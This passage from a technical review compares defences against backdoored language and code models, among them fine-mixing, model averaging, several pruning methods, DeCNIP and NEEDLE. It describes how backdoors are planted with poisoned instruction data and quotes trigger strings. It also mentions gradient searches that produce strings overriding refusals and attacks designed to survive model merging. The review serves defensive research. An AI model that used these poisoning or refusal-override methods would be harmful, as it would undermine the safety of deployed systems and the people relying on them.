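On a smaller set of Python tasks, performance sometimes dropped more. With one trigger, CodeT5's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 74.7 to 71.7, while attack success fell from 97% to zero.

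Yang and colleagues compared DeCE with other changes to training, a method that removes suspicious training examples, and filters on the model's inputs. They didn't compare it with clean fine-tuning or fine-pruning, so the results don't show whether DeCE would do better than either. They acknowledge that an attacker who expects DeCE could poison a larger share of the data so that the model learns the trigger early, though this would make the poisoning easier to notice.

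DeCE must be used while the model is learning from the poisoned examples. It would not help a developer who fine-tunes a poisoned encoder on clean data, because the backdoor is already in the weights and the new data contains no poisoned examples for DeCE to ignore.

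## Fine-mixing on a seven-billion-parameter language model (2026)

Fine-mixing also trains the suspect model on clean data, but it first moves the weights back towards values from before the poisoning. After the BERT experiments of 2022, *TARE* tested fine-mixing on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba with more than 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base. The researchers mainly wanted to know how much ordinary performance a model loses when it is repaired, and how much of that loss is related to the backdoor. Most of their work is on image classifiers, and they call the language-model tests exploratory.

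### A meaningless string and a fixed answer

The researchers planted the backdoor with 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. In 200 of them, they added a short, meaningless string as the trigger and replaced the answer with a fixed text. They trained Qwen on these examples for 150 steps with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

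This version of fine-mixing takes a weighted average of each suspect weight and its original value, whereas the 2022 version picks one or the other at random. The mixing ratio λ is the share of the original value, so a λ of 0.1 corresponds to a reserve ratio of 0.9. On BERT, averaging and random mixing had given almost the same results. The second stage fine-tuned the mixed model for 150 steps on 2,000 fresh Alpaca examples, compared with the 64 examples that the BERT defender had.

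### The same repair on a clean twin

Researchers usually work out the cost of a repair by comparing the poisoned model's performance before and after. But pruning or further training can harm any model, whether or not it has a backdoor. *TARE* therefore adds a twin, trained in the same way on the same examples, except that the 200 poisoned ones keep their original form. Both models then go through the same repair. With $Q$ for a model's score and $D$ for the repair, the two losses are

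$$c_{\text{def}} = Q(\theta_{\text{pois}}) - Q(D\theta_{\text{pois}}), \qquad c_{\text{clean}} = Q(\theta_{\text{twin}}) - Q(D\theta_{\text{twin}})$$

The first is the figure usually reported. The second is the tare, named after the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the scale reading. The difference, $c_{\text{def}} - c_{\text{clean}}$, is how much more the repair degrades the poisoned model than the twin.

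Qwen's score was its accuracy on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. At a mixing ratio of 0.2, the poisoned model fell from 67.75% to 65.90%, a reported loss of 1.85 points. Its twin without the backdoor fell from 68.50% to 67.45%, a loss of 1.05 points. The poisoned model therefore lost 0.80 points more than the twin, and more than half of its loss would have occurred without a backdoor.

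Those 0.80 points are not necessarily the effect of removing the backdoor, because the poisoned model started 0.75 points below its twin. A model that starts lower loses less in a repair that brings every model to about the same level. The final scores alone differ by 1.55 points. The researchers report both figures and don't claim that either isolates the effect of removal. They had tested whether a lower starting score changes the loss, using image classifiers without backdoors that they made about a point less accurate in two ways. Networks trained with some wrong labels lost about 0.65 points less in the repair than their twins, while networks trained on less data lost about as much as theirs. A difference in starting scores can therefore look like an effect of the backdoor.

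The image experiments also show how misleading the usual figure can be for fine-pruning. Over eleven runs on BackdoorBench's version of the BadNets attack, fine-pruning raised the poisoned networks' accuracy by 0.22 points but lowered the twins' by 1.05. With another attack, WaNet, even the twins gained 1.68 points. BackdoorBench's settings for that attack never lower the learning rate, which leaves the networks undertrained, and fine-pruning then completes their training. After the researchers corrected that one setting, fine-pruning lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.86 points. This supports the suggestion that the 2018 traffic-sign networks became more accurate after fine-pruning because their original training was incomplete. The fine-pruning studies on code models report no such twins, so the losses of utility they found may have little to do with the backdoors.

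### Five mixing ratios

The researchers tested fine-mixing at five mixing ratios on one poisoned Qwen model and its twin. At every ratio, the poisoned model did not give the attacker's answer to any of the 100 prompts containing the trigger.

| Mixing ratio λ | Poisoned model after repair | Twin after repair | Reported cost | Tare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.40% | 65.20% | 1.35 | 3.30 | −1.95 |
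| 0.2 | 65.90% | 67.45% | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 62.75% | 65.75% | 5.00 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 68.20% | 64.80% | −0.45 | 3.70 | −4.15 |
| 0.7 | 65.60% | 65.20% | 2.15 | 3.30 | −1.15 |

The drop in score doesn't rise or fall steadily with the ratio. At 0.5, the poisoned model gained almost half a point while the twin lost 3.70 points. Read literally, the difference would mean that having a backdoor to remove improved the model's result by four points, which is hard to believe.

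### Three samples of clean data

The researchers then kept the ratio at 0.5 and repeated the repair with different samples of 2,000 clean examples. The first row below is the run from the previous table.

| Clean sample | Reported cost | Tare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.45 | 3.70 | −4.15 |
| Second | 8.60 | 4.50 | 4.10 |
| Third | −0.70 | 0.60 | −1.30 |
| Average | 2.48 | 2.93 | −0.45 |

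All three repairs removed the backdoor. The first and third showed no loss of performance, but the second showed a loss of almost nine points, so a single run is not enough to estimate the loss. The 95% confidence interval for the average loss is −10.68 to 15.65 points. If the spread among these three runs is typical (a standard deviation of 5.3 points), estimating the average loss to within two points would take about 30 runs.

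Measurement error on MMLU is too small to explain this variation. A score on 2,000 questions has a standard error of about one point, much less than the gap between 8.60 and −0.70. The twin's drop in score also varied, from 0.60 to 4.50 points, so the instability does not depend on a backdoor. The instability also makes the comparison of mixing ratios uninformative, because changing the sample at one ratio changed the drop more than changing the ratio did with one sample.

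The researchers attribute the variation to the choice of clean examples. Unstable training is another possible cause, since the error briefly became very high in three of the 14 fine-tuning runs. Repeating the repair several times on the same sample would help distinguish these causes, but the researchers don't report doing so.

Measuring MMLU doesn't require knowing the trigger, so a defender could take advantage of the variation by running the repair on several samples and keeping the model with the highest score. They would need separate test questions to find out how accurate that model really is.

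### Either stage nearly removes this backdoor

Fine-tuning without mixing almost always removed the same kind of backdoor. The researchers poisoned eight copies of Qwen separately and fine-tuned each on 2,000 clean examples for 150 steps. The attack success rate fell to 5% or less in seven of them and to 9% in the eighth. But on BERT, plain fine-tuning had no effect on the sentiment backdoors. Qwen's larger clean dataset and the short training that planted its backdoor may each explain part of the difference.

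Mixing alone was also nearly enough to remove the backdoor. In a separate test, moving the weights 5% of the way back to their original values, with no fine-tuning, reduced attack success from 98% to 10%. MMLU accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.4%, so the performance lost in fine-mixing probably comes from the fine-tuning stage. The Qwen experiments don't show that the two stages together remove a backdoor that fine-tuning alone would leave in place.

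Fine-mixing might still reduce MMLU scores less than fine-tuning alone or fine-pruning. In the seven runs where fine-tuning alone brought attack success to 5% or less, the poisoned models lost an average of 8.74 MMLU points. Fine-pruning, with 20% of the feed-forward neurons removed, also succeeded on seven of the eight models, and those seven lost an average of 14.68 points. Across the successful runs of both methods, the average loss was 11.46 points, and the twins lost only 1.37 points less. Fine-mixing's average loss was much smaller, at 2.48 points, but its confidence interval includes the average losses from both other methods. The model in the fine-mixing test may also have had less to lose, because it started at 67.75%, while a poisoned Qwen in another test started at 71.35%.

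### Harder backdoors

A rare trigger string and one fixed answer make an easy test for the defence. On BERT, fine-mixing failed worst against trigger sentences. The clean data in *TARE* also came from the same collection as the examples used for poisoning. This helps the defender, because training on ordinary answers to similar instructions is likely to affect the weights that the backdoor uses.

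The measure of success is also narrow. Zero successes in 100 prompts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and only one particular text counts as a success. A backdoor in a code model can produce many variants of an insecure line in response to an ordinary programming task, and *TARE* did not test that kind of backdoor or Qwen's ability to write code. The researchers state that they did not test an attacker who plans for the defence, for example by tying the backdoor to weight changes that the model needs for its ordinary work.

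### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Model merging combines the weights of several models into one. As *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) explains, people normally do this to improve performance on one task or to combine skills from different tasks. Arora and colleagues used it as a repair. In its simplest form, the merged model is the average of the suspect model and $n-1$ others. If all of them started from the same pre-trained weights $W_{\text{pre}}$, and $\delta$ stands for the changes that each model's fine-tuning made, the average can be written as

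$$W' = W_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\delta_{\text{suspect}} + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{n-1}\right)$$

Averaging six models reduces the suspect model's changes to a sixth of their size, much as fine-mixing with a reserve ratio of about 0.17 would. The other models contribute their own knowledge of the task, which fine-mixing has to rebuild from clean examples. The two methods therefore need different things from the defender:

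| | Fine-mixing | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Other weights needed | The original pre-trained model | Several models with the same design, fine-tuned for the same task |
| Can those weights contain backdoors? | No | Yes, if the backdoors differ |
| Clean training data | Needed | Not needed |
| Further training | Needed | Not needed |

Arora and colleagues tested the method mostly on BERT, with five attacks on each of four classification tasks. They averaged one clean model with five models that each had a different backdoor. The last column shows how often an unpoisoned model chose the attacker's label for the same texts.

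| Task | Attack success, no defence | After averaging | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Question and answer pairs (QNLI) | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% |

Averaging removed most of the increase in attack success that poisoning had caused, though 11 points of it remained on QNLI. The 50.5% rate on OLID is only about 8 points above the unpoisoned model's. Over three runs, attack success varied by at most 1.5 points and accuracy by at most 0.5. Averaging needs no clean sample or further training, so it avoids the instability that fine-mixing showed on Qwen.

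Averaging also worked on larger models. On SST-2, it reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from nearly 100% to 7.0% on Llama2-7B and 5.0% on Mistral-7B, which are about the same size as the Qwen model. However, these models were classifying sentences, which is much simpler than answering open questions. Arora and colleagues also report repairing poisoned instruction-following models from a competition on detecting backdoors.

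The number and choice of partner models strongly affect how well averaging removes a backdoor. In one experiment, a rare-word backdoor from SST-2 still worked 99.5% of the time after averaging with a clean model trained on IMDB film reviews, and 78.0% of the time with one trained on Amazon product reviews. Averaging with both reduced the rate to 45.8%, and adding a third clean model, trained on Yelp reviews, reduced it to 13.1%. A backdoor is also more likely to survive if the attacker trains for longer. A model poisoned over nine passes through the data kept an attack success rate of 67.3% after averaging with a clean model trained for three, probably because the longer training had changed its weights more.

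A later attack on large language models showed a similar pattern. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to work through merging, and tests it against the averaging method of Arora and colleagues. The attack succeeded 91.67% of the time with two merged models and 87.5% with three, then fell to 16.67% with four, 4.17% with five and zero with six or seven. These rates are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used as few as 24 prompts. Even so, the drop between three and four models is too large to be chance. Averaging is therefore unreliable for a defender who can find only one or two other models to merge.

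Each added model can also introduce its own backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) points out that an attacker can put a backdoor into a merged model by supplying just one of its parts, without controlling the merging.

Both fine-mixing and averaging shrink all of the suspect model's changes, including the useful ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) tried to remove only the part that carries the backdoor. They fine-tuned a poisoned image model further on 2,000 pictures with the trigger, treated the resulting change in the weights as the direction of the backdoor, and moved the poisoned model's weights in the opposite direction. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, this reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 93.56% to 1.96% and accuracy from 67.23% to 63.85%. The model had scored 59.58% before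 its original fine-tuning, so the repair lost 44% of the accuracy gained from that fine-tuning, though the researchers describe the result as keeping about 95% of the model's accuracy. Unlike fine-mixing and averaging, the method also needs examples of the trigger or a good reconstruction of it.

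## Newer pruning methods for backdoored language models (2025 to 2026)

Pruning can in principle be more selective than fine-mixing or averaging, if the defender can tell which parts of the model carry the backdoor. Researchers who tested pruning on language models in 2025 and 2026 chose which parts to prune in very different ways, but often used the same name for the result.

### Several operations called pruning

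Fine-pruning (2018) removes neurons with low average activation on clean inputs, while the 2022 BERT baseline zeroes individual weights according to their size. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) remove attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that determine how much each token draws on the others. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) present DeCNIP, which weakens neurons that react to a trigger.

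Three papers use the label "Pruning" for different methods. Li and colleagues compare DeCNIP with a "Pruning" baseline from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which aims to make models more efficient to run and ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, cite the same paper for their baseline, but they rank weights by size alone and prune only the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), "Pruning" means the activation-based method of 2018, stopped when accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.

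| Method | What it scores | What it changes | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagain and colleagues, gradient version | Gradient of the error on clean data | Removes attention heads | Labelled clean data |
| Li and colleagues, DeCNIP | Change in activation when a trigger is present | Scales down neurons | The attacker's goal, harmful and harmless prompts |
| Li and colleagues, baseline | Size of a weight times size of its input | Zeroes weights | Sample text |
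| Iwahana and colleagues, baseline | Size of each number in the LoRA matrices | Zeroes half of those numbers | The LoRA matrices |

A result for "pruning" in one of these studies may therefore say nothing about pruning in another.

### Removing attention heads from BERT

Chapagain and colleagues tested six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune in BERT, using film-review sentences from SST-2. The trigger was a rare sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause in one backdoor, and a biblical or poetic writing style in the other. The defender doesn't know the trigger and can't use fine-mixing, because they have no clean copy of the original model.

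The gradient version gives head $h$ in layer $l$ the score

$$I_h^{l} = \sum_{\text{batches}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{h,\text{key}}^{l}} \right\rVert_2$$

where $L$ is the error on clean data and $W_{h,\text{key}}^{l}$ stands for the head's key weights, which help to determine which tokens it connects. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data, scores the heads, and removes the lowest-scoring ones a few at a time until accuracy falls below 85%. After putting back the most important heads from the last step, the defender applies the same pruning to the suspect model as it was before fine-tuning, and then fine-tunes that.

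A low score means clean training would barely change the head's key weights. A backdoor in such a head could survive fine-tuning for the same reason as one in a dormant neuron. But a useful head may also score low because it already works well.

The table shows how often the model still labelled negative sentences containing the trigger as positive. Accuracy on clean sentences was between 91% and 93% in every case.

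| Defence | Heads it removes | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | None | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| PURE, an earlier method | Chosen by variance, with the remaining attention normalised | 34.53% | 29.53% |
| Gradient | Lowest gradient | 31.71% | 30.29% |
| Gradient with sparsity | Lowest gradient, after training that penalises large weights | 33.62% | 31.56% |
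| Layer-wise | Lowest variance, from 20% of heads in early layers to 80% in late ones | 37.35% | 33.01% |
| Reinforcement learning | Lowest variance, with some random picks | 35.54% | 28.11% |
| Bayesian | Lowest uncertainty when parts of the model are randomly switched off | 37.37% | 29.52% |
| Random ensemble | Random, with several pruned models combined | 37.54% | 32.31% |

Chapagain and colleagues conclude that the gradient version works best against the sentence-structure trigger, and that reinforcement learning and the Bayesian version work best against the style trigger. However, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate did almost as well without removing any heads. It was 1.64 points behind the best pruning method on sentence structure, where its results had a spread of 3.86 points, and 0.11 points behind on style. Which heads are pruned also seems to matter little. On sentence structure,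 random pruning did about as well as the layer-wise and Bayesian versions, though it had the advantage of combining several models.

The remaining rates of around 30% include mistakes that an unpoisoned model would also make, but the study doesn't report how often those occur. Arora and colleagues found a rate of 16.8% on an unpoisoned BERT for a trigger based on sentence structure. If that figure holds for these test sentences, the backdoor still accounts for about 15 percentage points of the rate under the best method.

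This defender also had 60,570 labelled clean sentences, almost a thousand times as many as the 64 in the main fine-mixing experiments. The procedure uses clean data for scoring, for the accuracy limit and for fine-tuning, although the paper's introduction mentions defending a model without it. The paper only tests sentence classification, so it provides no evidence about generated code.

### Finding neurons with a reconstructed trigger

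DeCNIP applies to chat models with a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests. Li and colleagues planted such backdoors in five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four attacks. The triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024" and "cf".

The defender starts with 50 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones and a meaningless string of three tokens. A gradient-guided search repeatedly swaps tokens in the string to make the model's output for a harmful request more like its output for harmless ones. The resulting strings were mostly gibberish, but on average they worked nearly as often as the real triggers.

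DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the string, $A_{\text{trig}}$, and its average on normal inputs, $A_{\text{norm}}$. The normal average gives equal weight to harmless requests and to harmful ones without the string. It selects two groups of neurons:

$$C_{\text{main}} = \left\{ j : A_{\text{norm}} > 0,\; A_{\text{trig}} > 0,\; A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}} > \eta,\; \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}} > \lambda \right\}$$

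$$C_{\text{flip}} = \left\{ j : A_{\text{norm}} \cdot A_{\text{trig}} < 0,\; |A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}}| > \eta \right\}$$

Both activations are from neuron $j$. The limit $\eta$ sets the minimum absolute change, and $\lambda$ sets the minimum relative change. An invented example with $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$ shows what the rules select.

| Neuron | Normal activation | Activation with trigger | Selected? |
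|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2.0 | 2.2 | No, the change is too small |
| L | 2.0 | 3.5 | Yes, it rises by 75% |
| M | 8.0 | 9.2 | No, it rises by only 15% |
| N | −0.8 | 0.9 | Yes, its sign changes |
| O | 3.0 | 0.5 | No, it falls but stays positive |

As Neuron O shows, a trigger can work by suppressing normally active neurons, and the rules miss these neurons unless their sign changes.

The feed-forward layers in these models have three weight matrices. The first expands the input, the second is a gate that controls how much of the result passes through, and the third converts the result back to the original size. DeCNIP applies both rules to the first and third matrices but only the $C_{\text{main}}$ rule to the gate. It then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a damping factor, $\alpha$, without retraining the model. In total, it selected between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons.

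The procedure depends on the trigger slightly more than Li and colleagues suggest. They kept only strings that worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and a real defender can't set that threshold without knowing the trigger.

The search may also fail to find the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models and found that three gradient-guided searches never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, the searches produced strings that override a model's refusals in general. Li and colleagues may have found such strings too, and they don't report running their search on unpoisoned models. But their repair also worked against the original triggers, so the strings led to neurons that the backdoors use.

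Iwahana and colleagues offer a partial explanation for DeCNIP's success. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, different triggers for answering harmful requests changed the activations in similar directions, especially in the middle and later layers. But strings found by a gradient-guided search resembled the planted triggers less closely, so shared directions may not fully explain why DeCNIP works.

### Removing the neurons destroys the model's coding ability

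Despite the "pruning" in its name, DeCNIP damps the neurons it selects rather than removing them. The next table shows how different damping factors affect one of the four backdoors. A factor of 0 removes the neurons and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged. Each cell gives the attack success rate with the reconstructed triggers, then pass@1 on HumanEval.

| Model | Factor 0 | Factor 0.01 | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.25 | Factor 1 |
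|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14%, 0.49% | 0.27%, 4.51% | 0.97%, 47.92% | 1.81%, 48.52% | 86.53%, 48.90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42%, 0.85% | 2.36%, 1.34% | 4.72%, 79.34% | 41.67%, 79.51% | 78.47%, 80.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.17%, 1.59% | 4.72%, 12.68% | 4.75%, 57.36% | 8.61%, 59.05% | 26.53%, 60.37% |

Removing the roughly 0.1% of neurons that DeCNIP selects left the models almost unable to write working programs, whereas removing the least active 4% from CodeGen lowered pass@50 by only about half a point. The neurons DeCNIP selects are clearly also needed for ordinary tasks, contrary to what fine-pruning assumes about backdoors. This overlap makes sense for a backdoor that overrides refusals, because the model still has to interpret the request and write a competent answer.

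A factor of 0.1 kept most of the coding ability and nearly eliminated the backdoor. The paper's list of settings gives 0.01, but its main results match the figures for 0.1. The useful range can be narrow. On Qwen3, a factor of 0.25 left the attack working almost 42% of the time. A defender could look for a good value by using the reconstructed triggers to estimate how much of the backdoor remains, whereas fine-pruning provides no way to make that estimate.

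### Four pruning methods on the same backdoors

Li and colleagues also ran Chapagain and colleagues' gradient method, the 2023 compression method and PURE on the same models and attacks, so the results are directly comparable. Each cell gives attack success with the original trigger, then pass@1 on HumanEval, averaged over the four attacks.

| Model | No defence | Compression pruning | PURE | Gradient pruning | DeCNIP |
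|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36%, 11.28% | 20.93%, 4.05% | 20.90%, 1.18% | 27.95%, 0.46% | 10.45%, 10.74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08%, 48.99% | 37.02%, 2.23% | 58.89%, 0.61% | 50.11%, 12.40% | 0.18%, 47.58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01%, 45.92% | 25.56%, 43.63% | 14.38%, 19.67% | 13.37%, 22.88% | 0.27%, 43.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92%, 74.76% | 32.50%, 45.03% | 30.77%, 16.35% | 31.04%, 16.71% | 1.46%, 73.36% |
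| Qwen3-8B | 64.55%, 80.80% | 33.27%, 39.18% | 34.20%, 16.05% | 32.99%, 25.38% | 0.24%, 79.16% |

DeCNIP did best on both measures except on Gemma, where compression pruning kept slightly more coding ability but hardly weakened the backdoors. DeCNIP also reduced the average attack success rate on the much larger Llama-2-70B from 56.53% to 7.33%.

The other methods' lower attack rates may partly reflect damage to the models. An attack counts as successful only if the answer is harmful and follows the request, and a model that can barely write a program may also fail to produce such an answer. PURE and the gradient method may have done badly because they were designed for classifiers. Li and colleagues kept the default training settings and replaced the data with harmful requests, but they don't explain what they used instead of the 85% accuracy limit when there were no labels to predict.

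General conversation tests may not reveal damage to coding ability. Compression pruning lowered Llama-3.1's score on the HumanEval coding test from 48.99% to 2.23%, but its score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations rated out of 10, fell only from 7.89 to 7.04. Results from a third test, of answers to everyday instructions, are less reliable here because 12 of PURE's 20 scores are identical to those of another defence, probably due to a copying error.

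The Gemma averages understate how much DeCNIP lowered HumanEval scores, because they include a model whose score one attack had reduced to 0.98% before any repair. On the other three backdoored Gemma models, DeCNIP lowered the average score from about 61% to 57%.

Fine-tuning on safety examples, without selecting neurons, reduced attack success to about 2% on Gemma and 3% on Qwen3, and both models kept over 90% of their HumanEval score. On the two Llama models, more than half of the attacks still succeeded. On Qwen2.5, attack success fell to 1.22%, but the model's coding score also fell, from 74.76% to 0.43%. DeCNIP's advantage is therefore that it worked consistently across models.

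### Backdoors whose output is code

The DeCNIP experiments use HumanEval only to measure utility. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, and the researchers did not test whether DeCNIP would stop a model from suggesting insecure code.

A related method comes closer to that case. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, report an attack success rate of 0% against code-injection backdoors. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the defender to know the trigger. It removes a direction in the model's activations, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, and leaves every neuron in place. The direction $b$ comes from the average difference between activations on triggered and ordinary inputs. For each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's running activations in layers 12 to 34, the main step is

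$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

where $u$ is the part of $b$ that doesn't overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. After this step the matrix can no longer write anything along $b$. The correction for refusals is necessary because Kim and colleagues found a substantial overlap, and removing the whole backdoor direction made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. This is another case in which a backdoor shares parts of the model with ordinary behaviour.

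Kim and colleagues also describe BD-VAX, which does not require knowing the trigger. It creates several backdoored versions of the suspect model, looks for parts that change in similar ways, and uses them to identify suspicious components before fine-tuning.

### Zeroing half of the LoRA matrices

Iwahana and colleagues tested pruning as a baseline for a different repair, in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same goal as the suspected one, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests containing the known trigger. Because the two backdoors use similar activations, this also weakens the unknown one. The defender has to know the attacker's goal. When the planted backdoor instead made the model start each answer with a fixed insult, the attack on Llama still succeeded 62% of the time.

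For the comparison with pruning, they used LoRA to plant three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The pruning baseline sets the smallest 50% of the numbers in $B$ and $A$ to zero. They make up about 0.15% of the model's parameters. The description includes no fine-tuning afterwards.

Each cell below gives attack success on 99 harmful requests, then the MT-Bench score.

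| Trigger | No defence | LoRA pruning | Fine-tuning on refusals | Second backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84%, 5.30 | 74.75%, 5.49 | 57.58%, 5.40 | 1.01%, 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93%, 5.21 | 91.92%, 5.03 | 87.88%, 5.44 | 7.07%, 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78%, 5.04 | 70.71%, 5.31 | 24.24%, 5.32 | 2.02%, 5.19 |

Pruning stopped the attack on nine, one and seven of the 99 requests. It did not clearly lower the MT-Bench score, and the researchers did not measure coding separately. All the figures come from single runs.

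These results provide little evidence about activation-based fine-pruning, because the LoRA baseline doesn't use activations and can't change any of the original weights. The baseline also has little in common with the compression pruning that Li and colleagues tested on the same Llama model, even though both studies cite the same source. Compression pruning reduced attack success by more than half but nearly destroyed the model's ability to write code. The two studies used different attacks, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

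LoRA pruning is closer to fine-mixing. Setting all of $B$ and $A$ to zero would restore the original model, and zeroing half of their entries partly restores it. But this keeps the largest entries, which may matter most to the backdoor. Suppose $B$ is a column with entries 2 and 0.1, and $A$ is a row with entries 1 and 0.05. Their product changes the weights by 2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.005. Zeroing the two smallest entries, 0.1 and 0.05, removes the three small changes but leaves the change of 2.

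On BERT, selective mixing also kept the largest weight changes and removed less of the backdoor than random mixing. Shrinking every change equally avoids this problem, and in *TARE*, shrinking them slightly nearly removed the Qwen backdoor. A defender who has the LoRA matrices could do the same by multiplying $BA$ by 0.95, but Iwahana and colleagues don't report trying this.

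## Why tests on generative models cluster on code, and whether they succeeded

Two reviews of research on poisoned models disagree about whether fine-pruning works. Fendley and colleagues, whose 2025 review covers 65 papers on poisoning language models, describe fine-pruning and fine-mixing as "broadly effective". They write that all four papers they reviewed that tested either method found it effective, including two on code generation. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, from 2024, describes fine-tuning and pruning as ineffective against unseen attacks. Both reviews cite the same two papers on code for these conclusions, one by Schuster and colleagues and one by Aghakhani and colleagues.

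### The four papers behind the 2025 verdict

In the other two papers, the researchers tested defences on classifiers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in general models such as BERT before anyone fine-tuned them for a task. Their attacker doesn't know what the task will be and so can't aim for a particular label. Instead, the attacker trains the model to turn every input that contains a trigger into one fixed list of numbers, $\mathbf{v}_t$, while ordinary pre-training continues:

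$$L = L_{\text{BD}} + L_{\text{PT}}$$

Here $L_{\text{BD}}$ is the error on triggered inputs and $L_{\text{PT}}$ is the ordinary pre-training error. The user later adds a final layer that converts the model's output into a label. Triggered texts all produce the same $\mathbf{v}_t$, so they all get the same label.

The attacker can't choose which label a trigger will produce. Suppose $\mathbf{v}_t$ is (1, −1) and the final layer calls a text positive if its weighted sum is above zero. With final weights of (0.8, 0.3), the sum is 0.5, so the trigger makes texts positive. If the user's training ends at (0.2, 0.6) instead, the sum is −0.4 and the same trigger makes them negative. The researchers planted six triggers to make it likelier that each label had one. On film-review sentences, the fine-tuned BERT gave the attacker's label up to 100% of the time when that label was "positive" and up to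 93% when it was "negative". These figures are the best for each label over five training runs, so they overstate how well the attack typically works.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tried several defences and called one of them, pruning, "a promising direction", which is weaker than calling it effective. Fine-mixing, which relies on clean pre-trained weights, would not help against this attack.

The fourth paper, by Dong, Guo and Wang (2023), deals with language models inside database tools. Dong (2025) includes the work as a chapter in *Compliance Vulnerabilities and Test-time Governance in Transformers*. The triggers are invisible characters. One of the attack tests used WikiSQL, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, which is close to code generation. But the defence results cover only three tasks, in which a model judges the sentiment of single sentences. The defence was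 probably fine-mixing, because Zhang, Lyu and colleagues had tested that method on the same number and kind of tasks, and the 2023 paper cites their work but not the 2018 paper on fine-pruning.

| Paper | Repair | Task in the defence test | Researchers' own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Fine-pruning | Code completion | Appears effective against model poisoning, but lowers accuracy |
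| Aghakhani and colleagues | Fine-pruning | Code completion | Did not fully mitigate the attacks |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | Pruning | Classification | A promising direction |
| Dong, with Guo and Wang | Probably fine-mixing | Sentiment classification | Countermeasures have limitations |

The review's summary is least accurate for the paper by Aghakhani and colleagues, where models poisoned by two of the three attacks still suggested insecure code for more than half of the prompts after repair. The paper by Schuster and colleagues comes closest to the review's wording, although its abstract calls the existing defences "largely ineffective".

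The review's appendix may explain the mismatch. For each paper, Fendley and colleagues recorded whether the researchers tested the attack against defences, and which ones. They also recorded the attack success rate and the model's performance before and after poisoning. Their list does not include the attack success rate after a defence, even though the review defines persistence as that rate. Their verdict on the four papers presumably comes from their reading of each paper, and the review gives no figures to support it.

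Four papers are also a small share of the evidence. Of the 65 papers in the collection, 35 test whether attacks survive defences, most often the word filter ONION. The reviewers cite *Fine-mixing* when they describe the method, but it is not one of the four, perhaps because they searched for papers that present attacks.

### A stricter verdict on the same experiments

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* draws on 79 papers about attacks on code models. Its table of countermeasures compares defences by whether they fail against unseen attacks, reduce accuracy on clean data, or need a lot of computing. The entry for fine-tuning and pruning cites the two papers on code that Fendley and colleagues use and a third, *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, in which fine-pruning helped "to some extent".

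The two reviews can disagree because they apply different standards. The next table shows how the shared experiments look by three of them.

| Fine-pruned model | Did the attack get weaker? | Did it fall to the clean model's level? | Did the model keep its ordinary performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | Yes, for the top suggestion | No, it lost about 2 points |
| Pythia, SSL attack | Yes | No | No, it lost 6 to 7 points |
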